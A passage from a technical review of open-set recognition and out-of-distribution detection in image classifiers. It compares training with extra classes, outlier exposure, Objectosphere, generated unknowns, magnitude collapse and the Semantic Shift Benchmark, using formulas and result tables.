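Spectral normalisation limits how far a layer stretches Euclidean distance, which at the input is the distance between pixel values. This leaves a gap in the argument, because the lower bound applies equally to meaningful and meaningless changes. Shifting a photograph of a dog by a few pixels can change the pixel values more than replacing the dog with a raccoon, so the bound may preserve the effect of the shift more strongly than the difference between the two animals.

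The loose bound therefore has an advantage, because it lets the encoder shrink the effect of the shift and enlarge the effect of the swap. But then the guarantee no longer determines which of the two ends up farther away. That depends on the training labels, which include no raccoons. SNGP's good results on CIFAR show that the constraint is useful, but they do not show that preserving pixel distance is the reason.

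### Learning features without class labels

If training on the known labels narrows the features, one alternative is to learn the features through self-supervised training, which uses a task that needs no labels. SimCLR, a contrastive method, makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the encoder to give the two copies similar features and other photographs different ones. Another method rotates each photograph and trains the network to recognise the rotation. A distance score on the resulting features can then reject unusual images.

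Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that such features can miss exactly what matters. They assume that an image consists of two statistically independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and that x₁ alone is enough to solve the invented task. They further assume that the encoder keeps only what the task needs, in the sense that training minimises

$$L=I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y_1)$$

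Here, I measures how much information two variables share, z is the feature vector, y₁ is the answer to the invented task, and β sets the trade-off between compression and usefulness. Any z that minimises this loss and still solves the task shares no information with x₂. If the class labels depend only on x₂, no rejection score computed from z can separate known classes from unknown ones. Yang and colleagues call this label blindness and show that choosing different known classes doesn't help, because selecting images by x₂ adds no information about x₁.

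For example, an encoder can match two crops of the same photograph of a face by hair, skin and lighting, without representing the expression. Yang and colleagues found little response around the eyebrows and mouth in a heatmap of the image regions that influenced a SimCLR network.

Features are rarely completely independent of the expression, but weak dependence can be nearly as bad. Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate for guessing a label from limited information. With four equally likely expressions, random guessing is wrong 75% of the time. If the features carry only 0.1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the expression, even the best guess is wrong at least 58% of the time.

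To test for label blindness, Yang and colleagues held out a random quarter of the classes in three datasets. They call this adjacent out-of-distribution detection and present it as new, but it is essentially the usual test for open set recognition, where all the classes come from one dataset. The figures are AUROCs averaged over three splits:

| Features | Rejection score | Facial expressions | Car models | Food |
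|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | Softmax confidence | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR | Mahalanobis distance | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| SimCLR | Nearest neighbour | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Rotation | Mahalanobis distance | 0.466 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| Rotation | Nearest neighbour | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |

The rotation features did no better than chance, and SimCLR clearly beat chance only on food. All the networks were ResNet-50s, and the self-supervised ones trained for longer (500 passes through the data instead of 150), so neither a smaller network nor less training explains their poor results. But the rejection score might explain part of the gap, because Yang and colleagues used softmax confidence for the network trained with labels and distances for the others. Distance scores often do badly on similar classes even when the network has learned from labels.

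SimCLR did much better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where its results were respectable compared with the labelled network's. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the classes looking more different from one another and better matching what SimCLR learns. SimCLR also did well when the unknown images came from a very different dataset, which explains why earlier papers reported that features learned without labels could beat a labelled baseline.

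Yang and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of training, for instance with a contrastive loss that also treats different images of the same class as matching. This reduces the risk that the features won't reflect the class at all, but the labels still cover only the known classes.

The same proof applies to a network trained with labels if we treat naming the known classes as the task. Such a network can fail to encode the raccoon's tail, just as SimCLR can fail to encode expressions, if tails vary independently of the traits that separate the known classes. Labels probably helped in the tests on faces, cars and food because a trait that separates two known classes, such as the shape of the mouth, often separates the held-out classes too.

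## Does training on examples of other classes help?

Reconstruction, anchors and distance constraints use only images of the known classes, so training never directly rewards an encoder for separating dogs from raccoons. Known unknowns, which are training images from other classes that stand in for unknown ones, can provide that reward. If they include ring-tailed lemurs, a response to ringed tails helps the network tell lemurs from dogs, so training strengthens that response instead of letting it decay. The response can then help the network reject raccoons, even though it wasn't trained on any.

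Some ways of using known unknowns can also damage the features of the known classes if the known unknowns resemble those classes too closely.

### An extra output class

The simplest method adds one output to the classifier. A network that classifies dogs, frogs and birds gets a fourth output, and training images of anything else, such as lemurs, fire engines and teapots, all have the fourth label. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over the four classes. At test time, a high probability for the fourth class leaves little for the other three, so a threshold on the largest known-class probability rejects the image. Object detectors commonly use such a class for image regions that contain nothing of interest.

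An older variant needs no extra images. Dhamija and colleagues, in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trace it to Matan and colleagues (1990), who added a constant to the denominator of softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{v_k}}{e^{\alpha}+\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

Here v_k is the logit of class k, and α sets the size of the constant. With α = 3, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.70, while logits of 1, −2 and −3 give it only 0.12. Ordinary softmax gives the first class 0.94 in both cases.

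A trained extra class replaces the constant with a logit that depends on the image. That logit is a weighted sum of the features, so the region where it is the largest is convex, which means that if the features of a lemur image and a fire engine image both fall inside the region, so does every point between them. Dhamija and colleagues object that this forces all unknowns into one part of feature space, even those that resemble a known class. They trained a network on handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as the extra class, and tested it on characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Most of the characters fell in the extra class's region, but many fell among the digits, some with high confidence.

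An extra output can also learn without labelled examples of its own. Taha, Montavon and Körber (2025), in *Drainage*, use a loss that drops whenever probability moves from a wrong class to the extra output, so images that the network cannot classify go to that output. In one test, they gave every training image of a 7, 8 or 9 a random label from 0 to 6, and the trained network then assigned new images of those digits to the extra output. But the network had trained on all three digits, so the digits were in effect known unknowns with wrong labels.

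### Pushing known unknowns towards the origin

Dhamija and colleagues propose leaving out the extra output and training the network to be undecided about known unknowns. Their entropic open-set loss is

$$L_E=\begin{cases}-\log p_y & \text{for an image of known class } y\\[4pt] -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k & \text{for a known unknown}\end{cases}$$

where K is the number of known classes. For a known unknown, the loss is lowest when every class has a probability of 1/K. With three classes the minimum is ln 3, or about 1.10, whereas a lemur with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has a loss of 2.40.

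This loss also tends to shorten feature vectors. If the last layer has no constants, a feature vector of zero gives every class a logit of zero, and therefore equal probabilities. Zero isn't the only solution, because a long vector at right angles to all the class weights gives the same logits. The Objectosphere loss removes that freedom by acting on the length directly:

$$L_{\text{obj}}=L_E+\lambda\begin{cases}\max(\xi-\lVert z\rVert,\,0)^2 & \text{for a known class}\\[4pt] \lVert z\rVert^2 & \text{for a known unknown}\end{cases}$$

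Here ξ is the minimum length for known classes, and λ is the penalty's weight. With ξ = 10 and λ = 1, the penalty is 9 for a dog whose vector has length 7, zero for a dog at length 12, and 9 for a lemur at length 3.

Both losses exaggerate a difference that ordinary training often produces. In the digit network, feature vectors had an average length of 94.9 for known images and 32.3 for unknown ones after ordinary training. The averages were 50.1 and 1.5 with the entropic loss, and 76.8 and 2.2 with the Objectosphere loss.

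To compare the methods, Dhamija and colleagues set a threshold that accepts 1% of unknown images and measured the share of known images that each system both accepted and named correctly. The CIFAR-10 networks used half of CIFAR-100's groups of related classes as known unknowns, and the other half served as unknowns in the test:

| Training | Digits against Devanagari | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against house numbers |
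|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 7.8% | 23.4% | 46.0% |
| Extra class | 75.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| Entropic loss | 95.8% | 35.0% | 42.8% |
| Objectosphere | 96.6% | 36.0% | 50.7% |
| Objectosphere, confidence × magnitude | – | 43.3% | 54.5% |

On digits, the two new losses did far better than adding an extra class. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unknowns, all three methods performed about equally well, and a clear lead appeared only when softmax confidence was multiplied by feature magnitude. With house numbers as the unknowns, the entropic loss did worse than training without any examples of other classes.

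The choice of known unknowns also mattered. A digit network trained with letters as known unknowns could reject CIFAR photographs, but one trained with CIFAR photographs was no better at rejecting letters. Photographs are so unlike digits that a network can separate the two without learning much about the shape of a digit.

Objectosphere also clearly outperformed OpenMax on digits, which fits poorly with the theory of open space risk. Its loss sets no upper limit on the length of a known image's vector, and its confidence score stays high as a vector grows in the direction of a class. Objectosphere therefore accepts an unbounded region, whereas OpenMax limits the region of logit vectors it accepts. The comparison is uneven, because Objectosphere trained on letters and OpenMax did not. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that unknown images often gather near the origin. Objectosphere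 rejects vectors there, and few unknown images land in the region far from the origin that it wrongly accepts.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used nearly the same loss as the entropic one, but gave known unknowns an adjustable weight, which they set to 0.5 for images. The larger difference was in the data. Dhamija and colleagues picked a few related classes as known unknowns, while Hendrycks and colleagues drew theirs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection from the web, after removing the CIFAR images. They then fine-tuned classifiers that had already learned the known classes.

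Training on examples of other classes raised the AUROC of softmax confidence, averaged over several collections of unknown images, from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. For TinyImageNet, where the examples came from other ImageNet classes, it rose from 0.649 to 0.922. The unknown images included textures and artificial noise, so the averages probably overstate how well the networks would reject a class that resembles a known one.

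Outlier exposure also helped density models that assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images they were trained on. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned one such model to give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than the outliers. Its AUROC rose from 0.158 to 0.758 against house numbers, but only from 0.524 to 0.685 against CIFAR-100.

Variety seems to matter more than quantity. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 10, 30 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, and the area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3%, respectively. Adding classes beyond 30 barely helped. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its only outliers were the ten CIFAR-10 classes. But 50,000 images from the web collection worked almost as well as a much larger sample.

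Training on outliers that resembled the known classes had mixed effects. On text, outliers worked better after preprocessing made them resemble the known data, since the network could no longer rely on superficial cues. On images, giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest unknowns but slightly weakened detection of noise. Known images with added noise were useless as outliers for complex data, because the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else.

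### Generated unknowns

A system can also generate its own known unknowns. A generative adversarial network trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Neal and colleagues (2018) used this approach to make "counterfactual" images. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (Brignac and Mahalanobis, 2024) describes the method as generating counterexamples to the known classes and using them to train a classifier with an extra class.

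Generated images have helped less than real ones. On TinyImageNet, *OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) lists an AUROC of 0.586 for the counterfactual images and 0.577 for softmax confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues compared generated and real outliers on one architecture, with a different generator. For CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.881 with neither, 0.896 with generated images and 0.972 with real ones (outlier exposure). For CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.672, 0.693 and 0.779.

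Kong and Ramanan generate feature vectors instead of images. They first train an ordinary classifier on the known classes and freeze it, then train a generator G and a discriminator D on its features:

$$\max_D\min_G\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[\log D(z)]+\lambda_o\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{known unknown}}[\log(1-D(z))]+\lambda_G\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{noise }u}[\log(1-D(G(u)))]$$

D(z) is the estimated probability that the features z come from a known class, and it is used directly as the rejection score. The weight λ_o controls the influence of real unknowns, and λ_G that of generated ones. The generator is trained to produce features that the discriminator classifies as known, which should give the discriminator difficult examples near the known classes.

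If the generator succeeds completely, though, its features are indistinguishable from known ones and the discriminator performs no better than chance. Kong and Ramanan therefore save the discriminator at many points during training and keep the version that best separates known images from a validation set of real outliers. They found this step crucial, because neither the final version nor the one with the lowest training error worked.

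With λ_o set to zero, real outliers are used only to choose which version of the model to keep. In that setting, the AUROC on TinyImageNet was 0.907 on features and 0.795 on raw pixels. A nearest-neighbour score on the same kind of features reached 0.692. If the gap between 0.907 and 0.692 isn't mostly due to using real outliers to choose the version, the frozen features hold much more information about unknown classes than a simple distance can use. Kong and Ramanan report that the method still works when the validation outliers come from a different distribution than the test unknowns.

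Brignac and Mahalanobis separate the two jobs further, using one network to reject unknowns and another to classify known classes. Their AUROC on TinyImageNet was 0.724, barely above the 0.722 they report for outlier exposure in a single network. Their rejection network had also trained on half of the "unknown" classes, so its result is better than it would be on truly new classes.

### Five training methods and five scores

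In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) tested how these training methods combine with post-hoc scores. Two of their five training methods, cross-entropy and adversarial reciprocal points, use only known classes. The other three add known unknowns through an extra class, outlier exposure or Objectosphere. They trained every network from scratch and paired each of the five methods with softmax confidence, the maximum logit, OpenMax, PostMax and GHOST.

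The small tests have four known classes from CIFAR-10 and either 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. An equal number of other CIFAR-100 classes serve as known unknowns, so there are 10 or 50 of those too. The large tests are three ImageNet protocols. In the first, the known classes look quite different from the known unknowns. In the second and third, the two groups are much more alike.

The figures below use softmax confidence and give the area under the open-set classification rate curve as a percentage. This area cannot exceed closed-set accuracy:

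| Training | CIFAR, 50 unknown classes | ImageNet 1 | ImageNet 2 | ImageNet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.4 | 75.6 | 64.9 | 78.1 |
| Reciprocal points | 90.6 | 76.4 | 66.1 | 78.4 |
| Extra class | 96.3 | 77.5 | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.2 | 77.4 | 66.9 | 77.7 |
| Objectosphere | 96.2 | 77.7 | 67.8 | 78.1 |

On CIFAR, training on known unknowns improved results by as much as 5.9 points. Most of that came from better rejection, since the extra class raised AUROC from 0.916 to 0.984 but closed-set accuracy only from 97.1% to 97.7%. The gains were smaller on the first two ImageNet protocols, and there was no gain on the third.

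Better scores reveal a larger problem. On the second protocol, outlier exposure and Objectosphere beat cross-entropy with softmax confidence and OpenMax, but fell below it with the other three scores. On the third protocol, they rarely helped at all:

| Training | Softmax confidence | OpenMax | Maximum logit | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.1 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
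| Reciprocal points | 78.4 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| Extra class | 77.8 | 78.5 | 78.7 | 79.7 | 79.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 77.7 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Objectosphere | 78.1 | 78.0 | 77.6 | 76.9 | 78.3 |

Outlier exposure scores below cross-entropy in every column, and Objectosphere scores below it in three. Many of these differences are small, and the ImageNet results don't include a measure of variation between training runs, so a gap of a few tenths may be noise. Repeating the second protocol with a vision transformer gave a broadly similar pattern.

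Wang, Vaze and Han (2025) had found that outlier exposure does poorly at scale, and attributed this to how the groups of classes relate to one another. But training with an extra class on the same images did better than cross-entropy with four of the five scores, so the images alone can't explain the damage from outlier exposure.

### Magnitude collapse

Van den Bergh and colleagues trace the damage to what they call magnitude collapse, in which known classes end up with short feature vectors. Outlier exposure and Objectosphere both push the features of known unknowns towards the origin, and the features of any known class that resembles them move there too.

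Suppose there are ten known classes, wolves are among the known unknowns, and the network cannot distinguish certain wolves from certain dogs. The target for such an image is a dog probability of 1 if it is a dog, and 0.1 for every known class if it is a wolf. If both cases have equal weight, the loss is lowest when the network assigns 0.55 to dog and 0.05 to each of the other nine classes. The dog logit then exceeds the others by only ln(0.55/0.05), or about 2.4. The network can easily keep the gap that small by shortening the feature vector, so these dogs end up near the origin, where they are harder to tell from frogs and from unknown classes.

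With an extra class, the best compromise is a probability of 0.5 for dog, 0.5 for the extra class and almost 0 for the other nine. The dog logit has to match the extra class's logit, but both can be far above the rest, so the feature vector can stay long. Softmax confidence in dog is low either way, but the maximum logit can remain high, with the dog logit still far above the frog logit.

The ImageNet networks show signs of this. On the third protocol, outlier exposure with softmax confidence separated known from unknown images slightly better than cross-entropy did (an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.864), but closed-set accuracy fell from 85.7% to 84.6%. The system also tended to accept and correctly name images less often when they came from known classes with shorter average vectors. For outlier exposure and Objectosphere, average magnitude accounted for up to 38% of the variation in this rate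 across classes. On the first protocol, where the known unknowns look different, the link was usually negligible.

Van den Bergh and colleagues then reproduced the effect with handwriting. The known classes were the ten digits, the letters a to m were known unknowns, and the letters n to z were unknown. A handwritten 1 can look exactly like an i or an l, and a 9 can look like a g. The table gives the percentage of digits accepted and correctly named, with ranges that cover all five scores:

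| Training | Digit 1 | Digit 9 | Other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.1–97.6 | 89.5–91.9 | 86.7–97.9 |
| Reciprocal points | 86.7–96.9 | 89.5–92.2 | 83.8–98.0 |
| Extra class | 67.0–94.8 | 92.4–95.6 | 95.2–99.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 65.7–86.6 | 94.2–97.2 | 96.7–99.8 |
| Objectosphere | 58.1–88.7 | 93.6–95.3 | 97.7–99.6 |

Outlier exposure and Objectosphere together accepted and correctly classified between 58.1% and 88.7% of 1s, while results for nearly all the other digits improved. Even for 9, which resembles one of the letters, results were better than with cross-entropy, so such a resemblance does not always cause harm.

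The extra class did not fully protect digit 1 either. Its scores ranged from 67.0% to 94.8%, though the best was still well above the best for outlier exposure. This fits the wolf example, which suggests that an extra class lowers confidence in ambiguous images but leaves information in the features that a suitable score can recover.

### How long a feature vector has to be

Van den Bergh and colleagues explain why an extra class keeps vectors long with a bound on feature magnitude. Cross-entropy rewards high confidence in the correct output, including the extra one. Suppose the target is a probability above 1 − ε with C outputs. In the worst case, all the other C − 1 logits are tied for second place, and the correct logit must lead them by more than

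$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}+\ln(C-1)$$

If the largest of 1,000 outputs leads each of the others by at least ln 99 + ln 999, or about 4.6 + 6.9 = 11.5, its softmax probability is at least 0.99. In a last layer without bias terms, the lead is proportional to the length of the feature vector when the vector's direction is fixed. If each unit of length adds 0.5 to the lead, any vector in that direction longer than about 23 gets a probability of at least 0.99.

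The bound is sufficient but not always necessary. If only one other class has a non-negligible probability, a lead just above 4.6 is enough, which takes a length of about 9.2. Either way, the vector must be well away from the origin unless the class weights grow to compensate, which weight decay discourages. Training with an extra class pushes the vectors of known unknowns away from the origin, along with those of known classes. In outlier exposure, known unknowns have no correct class, so training pushes their vectors towards the origin instead.

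In the networks with an extra class, known unknowns still had somewhat shorter vectors than known classes, so scores that use magnitude continued to work. On the third ImageNet protocol, switching from softmax confidence to PostMax raised the share of correct decisions from 70.7% to 79.4% in the paper's detailed results, a gain of 8.7 points, although the paper gives the gain as 8.3. These decisions use a threshold chosen in advance on validation images.

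Most of that gain only brought the extra class level with cross-entropy, which already made 78.2% correct decisions with softmax confidence. Cross-entropy with PostMax made 79.1%, so the extra class was only 0.3 points ahead when both used the better score. With softmax confidence, the two networks had almost the same AUROC and closed-set accuracy, which suggests that the extra class's low 70.7% came from a badly placed threshold. One possible reason is that known unknowns in the validation set are easier to reject than new classes, because the network was trained on similar examples.

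### When gains add up

Without known unknowns, the gains from training and scoring were almost independent. On the first ImageNet protocol, training with reciprocal points raised the area under the curve by 0.8 points, scoring with GHOST raised it by 1.5, and using both raised it by 2.3. Someone who trains only on known classes can therefore choose the training method and the scoring method separately. This evidence is limited because only two of the five training methods avoid known unknowns, and their results were very close.

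The benefit of training on known unknowns depends on which score the network is paired with. On the third protocol, adding PostMax to cross-entropy gained 0.8 points, while training with an extra class and scoring with softmax confidence lost 0.3. Combining the extra class with PostMax gained 1.6 points, more than the sum of the separate effects. Objectosphere with softmax confidence matched cross-entropy, but adding PostMax put it 1.2 points below cross-entropy. PostMax divides by feature magnitude, so it is particularly sensitive to training that distorts magnitude.

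The extra class with GHOST or PostMax gave the best result on all three ImageNet protocols, at 78.2, 72.2 and 79.7. Cross-entropy with the same scoring methods reached 77.1, 69.1 and 78.9, so training on known unknowns added 1.1, 3.1 and 0.8 points. Closed-set accuracy rose by almost as much on the first two protocols, by 1.0 and 2.9 points, so much of the gain on those two probably came from classifying known classes more accurately. Auxiliary labelled classes similarly improved the features in Dietterich and Guyer's test.

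The extra class's success at scale also reverses an earlier finding by Hendrycks and colleagues that classifiers with a reject class were less competitive than ordinary classifiers trained with outlier exposure. A ranking of methods on small images may therefore not hold on ImageNet, especially if the known unknowns in the small test look nothing like the known classes.

### What unlabelled data can guarantee

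Known unknowns may not represent the classes a system will meet. Images from the place where the system will work are more relevant, even if unlabelled. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows that such data can guarantee a minimum rate of rejecting unknowns. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that it holds with a chosen probability and up to a chosen error.

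Their method needs a clean set of known images, an unlabelled set in which a share α of images are unknown, and any detector that gives unusual images high anomaly scores. Let F₀, F_a and F_m be the shares of known, unknown and unlabelled images that score at most x. The unlabelled set is a mixture, so

$$F_m(x)=(1-\alpha)F_0(x)+\alpha F_a(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad F_a(x)=\frac{F_m(x)-(1-\alpha)F_0(x)}{\alpha}$$

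Suppose a tenth of the unlabelled images are unknown, and that 90% of clean images and 82% of unlabelled images score at most 5. Then, without labelling any unknown images, we can calculate that F_a(5), the fraction of them that score at most 5, is (0.82 − 0.9 × 0.9)/0.1 = 0.1. Rejecting every image that scores above 5 therefore catches 90% of the unknown images and wrongly rejects 10% of the known ones.

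Real data give only estimates of F₀ and F_m, and dividing by a small α magnifies their errors. If the method aims to miss a share q of unknowns, it misses at most q + ε with probability at least 1 − δ when each set contains more than

$$n=\frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

images. With q, ε and δ all at 0.05, the guarantee is a rejection rate of at least 90%, with 95% probability. It takes about 7,900 images per set if half the unlabelled images are unknown, about 315,000 if a tenth are, and about 35 million if one in a hundred is. In simulations with up to 10,000 examples per set, the method often fell short of its target when both α and the sets were small.

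An upper bound on α is enough if unknown images tend to get higher anomaly scores than known ones. If the true α is 0.1 but is set to 0.2, the estimate of F_a(5) in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The method then lowers the threshold, which keeps the guarantee but rejects more known images.

The guarantee limits how many unknowns the detector misses, however poor the detector is, but it does not limit how many known examples it wrongly rejects. If an encoder maps raccoons so close to dogs that their scores have the same distribution, a threshold that rejects 90% of raccoons also rejects 90% of dogs. Unlabelled data can reveal feature collapse in this way, but no choice of threshold can fix it.

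The method has two pieces of information that were unavailable in the setting where Fang and colleagues proved detection unlearnable: a sample that contains unknown inputs and a limit on their share. It also assumes that future unknowns come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled set. The guarantee still holds if their share changes, but it does not cover a new kind of unknown, such as a fox when the only unknown animals in the unlabelled photographs were raccoons.

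## Is a better closed-set classifier enough?

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze and colleagues found that networks that classify known classes more accurately also reject unknown classes better, and that a carefully trained cross-entropy network using the maximum logit score matches methods built for the task. This is the strongest case against the assumption behind reciprocal points, distance constraints and known unknowns, which is that ordinary training is not enough. If the findings hold in general, learning features and classifier together is not much of an obstacle, and early results were poor mostly because the classifiers were weak.

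The opposite result seemed just as plausible beforehand, because a network that fits dogs, frogs and birds more closely might discard more of the information that distinguishes a raccoon from them.

Vaze and colleagues first compared three methods: cross-entropy with softmax confidence, adversarial reciprocal points, and adversarial reciprocal points with generated images. They tested all three on the standard benchmarks, using the small convolutional network common in this literature and five splits of each dataset into known and unknown classes. The correlation between closed-set accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

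That figure partly reflects differences between datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to distinguish from digits left out of training, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet. Pooling the two datasets would produce a high correlation even if more accurate classifiers for TinyImageNet were no better at rejecting unknowns.

An ImageNet experiment avoids this problem by keeping the classes fixed and changing the network. Across several families of architecture, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and rejection of unknown ones was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't. Within the ResNet family, it was 0.99 and 1.00. But members of a family differ mainly in size, so size could be improving both accuracy and rejection. A vision transformer did not fit the trend, but its pretraining had included some of the "unknown"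 classes.

Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it correctly classifies about 80% of the images it labels with 0.8 confidence. Cross-entropy produces a calibrated classifier when training data are unlimited, so they expect networks with fewer test errors to be better calibrated, and low confidence to be a better sign of an unknown class.

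The last step does not follow, because calibration is defined on the known classes. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on dogs, frogs and birds and still be 97% confident that a raccoon is a dog. The familiarity hypothesis is a better explanation. A network that responds more reliably to a dog's muzzle and ears makes fewer mistakes on dogs and also gives them higher logits than it gives animals without those features.

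### What better training achieved

Vaze and colleagues then improved the cross-entropy network with standard techniques from image classification. The table shows the cumulative effect on TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes and the maximum logit as the rejection score:

| Training | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data, random cropping | 64.3% | 0.696 |
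| 200 passes, smoothly falling learning rate | 77.7% | 0.748 |
| Stronger random changes to the images | 79.8% | 0.766 |
| 600 passes, with the learning rate restarted twice | 82.5% | 0.782 |
| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 85.3% | 0.840 |

The correlation between accuracy and AUROC across these settings was 0.93. This is better evidence than the pooled figure because the dataset and network stay the same.

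But accuracy and AUROC do not rise at the same rate. Moving from 100 to 200 passes with a better schedule raised accuracy by 13.4 points and AUROC by 0.052. Warm-up and label smoothing raised accuracy by only 1.7 points and AUROC by 0.048, so they probably helped rejection in some way other than reducing mistakes. One possibility is that label smoothing made feature magnitude a better sign of unknown classes, as it did in Bahavan and colleagues' tests.

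The experiment also explains why earlier methods seemed to improve so much on the baseline. The usual baseline on TinyImageNet, an AUROC of 0.577 for softmax confidence, came from networks trained for only 30 passes over the data, according to the published code. Training for 100 passes raises it to 0.689. That is about the same as the 0.688 reported for reciprocal points with the standard encoder, which had looked like a gain of 0.111.

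The next table compares AUROCs on all six standard benchmarks. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 use four CIFAR-10 classes as known and 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as unknown:

| Method | Digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, as published | 0.978 | 0.886 | 0.677 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Softmax confidence, better training | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.901 | 0.956 | 0.940 | 0.827 |
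| Maximum logit, better training | 0.993 | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.830 |
| OpenHybrid, as published | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.793 |
| Reciprocal points with generated images, as published | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.910 | 0.971 | 0.951 | 0.782 |
| Reciprocal points with generated images, better training | 0.992 | 0.968 | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.967 | 0.825 |

The cross-entropy network's average AUROC rose 0.156 above its published baseline. About nine tenths of that gain came from better training and the rest from replacing softmax confidence with the maximum logit. Reciprocal points also improved with better training, and their average was then within 0.001 of the maximum logit's. The counterfactual image method of Neal and colleagues gained even more on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC rose from 0.699 to 0.872.

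OpenHybrid still has the best result on CIFAR-10. Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce its published figures, probably because they used a tenth of the training passes and a tenth of the batch size. The comparison therefore leaves open whether training a classifier and a density model jointly has an advantage, and finding out would take much more computation.

### What the logit adds

Because softmax only compares the classes with each other, its confidence can be higher for a raccoon than for a dog. Suppose beagles and foxhounds are both known classes:

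- A beagle with logits of 12 and 11 has a maximum logit of 12 and a softmax confidence of 0.73.
- A raccoon with logits of 6 and 2 has a maximum logit of 6 and a softmax confidence of 0.98.

A threshold on the maximum logit can accept the beagle and reject the raccoon, but no threshold on softmax confidence can.

In the 100-pass TinyImageNet network, using the maximum logit instead of softmax confidence raised the AUROC from 0.689 to 0.696 but lowered the area under the open-set classification rate curve from 0.514 to 0.507. When a network gives beagle and foxhound similar scores, it often picks the wrong one. Softmax confidence ranks such images below correctly classified ones, which increases the area under that curve but does not affect AUROC.

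### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues considered the standard benchmarks inadequate. In CIFAR+10, a network might train on images of airplanes, cars, ships and trucks and then have to reject bicycles, bees, porcupines and babies. With only four classes to train on, it has little chance to learn what makes a class new, and it may be responding to differences in colour or texture.

Their replacement, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, covers birds, cars, aircraft and ImageNet. Within each of the first three, all the classes are variants of one kind of thing, so a network trained on a hundred bird species has a fair chance of learning how bird species differ.

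The benchmark also sorts unknown classes by their resemblance to known ones. For birds, annotators labelled every photograph for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Averaging these labels gives each species a list of 312 frequencies, and comparing the lists shows which unknown species share the most attributes with a known one. For ImageNet, the easy and hard sets are based on the number of steps in the semantic tree from an unknown class to each of the 1,000 known classes, added together.

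Networks that classify birds, cars and aircraft usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains some of the classes the benchmark treats as unknown. Vaze and colleagues therefore started from weights trained without labels on photographs of places.

With maximum logit scoring, the ordinary network's AUROC fell from 0.883 on easy unknowns to 0.793 on harder ones for birds, from 0.907 to 0.823 for aircraft, and from 0.787 to 0.728 for ImageNet. Reciprocal points did worse on birds and aircraft and about 0.01 better on ImageNet, so the ordinary network was again competitive. But its AUROC on the harder unknowns, which resemble the known classes, was much lower than on most of the standard benchmarks, where it exceeded 0.9.

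In the car results, the network classified 97.1% of known cars correctly, but the area under its open-set classification rate curve was 0.811 for the harder unknown cars. Classifying the known cars more accurately could increase that area very little, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from failing to separate known cars from unknown ones.

The benchmark also shows that openness is a poor measure of difficulty. The easy and hard ImageNet sets have the same openness, but their AUROCs differ by 5 to 6 points. When Vaze and colleagues increased the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000, openness rose from 18% to 59% by the 2013 formula, but AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points.

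### Outlier exposure on small and large datasets

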